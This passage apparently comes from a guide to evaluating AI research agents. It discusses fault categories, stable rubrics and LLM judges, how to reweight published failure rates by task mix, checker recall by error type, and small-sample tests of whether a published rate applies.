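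Categories of faults usually stay useful longer than the percentages attached to them. Missing software libraries were a common problem in *EXP-Bench* but not in *SWE-bench Science*, where the researchers had set up the software. "Missing library" is still a sensible category for an evaluator who starts with an empty machine. But an old list of categories can leave out new faults, so evaluators also have to read some failed runs without using the list.

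A scoring method stays useful if evaluators can apply it to old and new work in the same way, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did with CRED. Wan and Zhu fixed their rubrics before looking at the final runs and used the same judge for every agent. If an evaluator later replaces the judge with a better model, identical reports may get different scores. Keeping the old reports and logs solves this, because evaluators can then use the new judge to grade both old and new work.

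### Using a published rate for new work

Someone who wants to apply a published rate to their own work needs a close match in the model, harness, budget and amount of human help. The criterion for failure also has to be the one they care about. If only the mix of tasks differs, they can reweight the published results:

expected failure rate = sum of (share of each task type in the new work × failure rate for that type)

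This works only if every task type has a published failure rate and those rates stay the same in the new setting. Suppose a team's work is 30% monitoring, 30% serving code and 40% literature reviews. At OpenAI's rates, the first two would add about 29 percentage points to the team's failure rate (0.3 × 21% + 0.3 × 75%). With no rate for the literature reviews, they could add anywhere from 0 to 40 points, so the expected failure rate is between 29% and 69%. Applying the overall rate of 54% would hide this uncertainty.

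The same method works for a checker's recall, with error types in place of task types. Recall by type matters because a checker can be good at finding one kind of error and useless at finding another, as o3 was in SPOT with equation errors and duplicated figures, respectively. The subject can matter too, as it did when GPT-5.5 checked astrophysics and machine learning papers with the same long prompt. Precision is harder to apply to new papers because it also depends on how many errors they contain.

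A team can use a small test of its own to detect a large difference from a published failure rate. If a published rate of 54% applied to the team's work, about 7 to 15 failures would be normal in 20 independent attempts. Two failures would be strong evidence that the rate doesn't apply. Nine would be weak evidence either way, because that result fits a true rate of 40% only slightly better than one of 54%. For a fair comparison, the team would need to choose the 20 tasks before seeing how the agent does on them, and check the finished work as carefully as the original evaluators did. Otherwise a lower failure rate may only mean that the team picked easier tasks or missed some errors.
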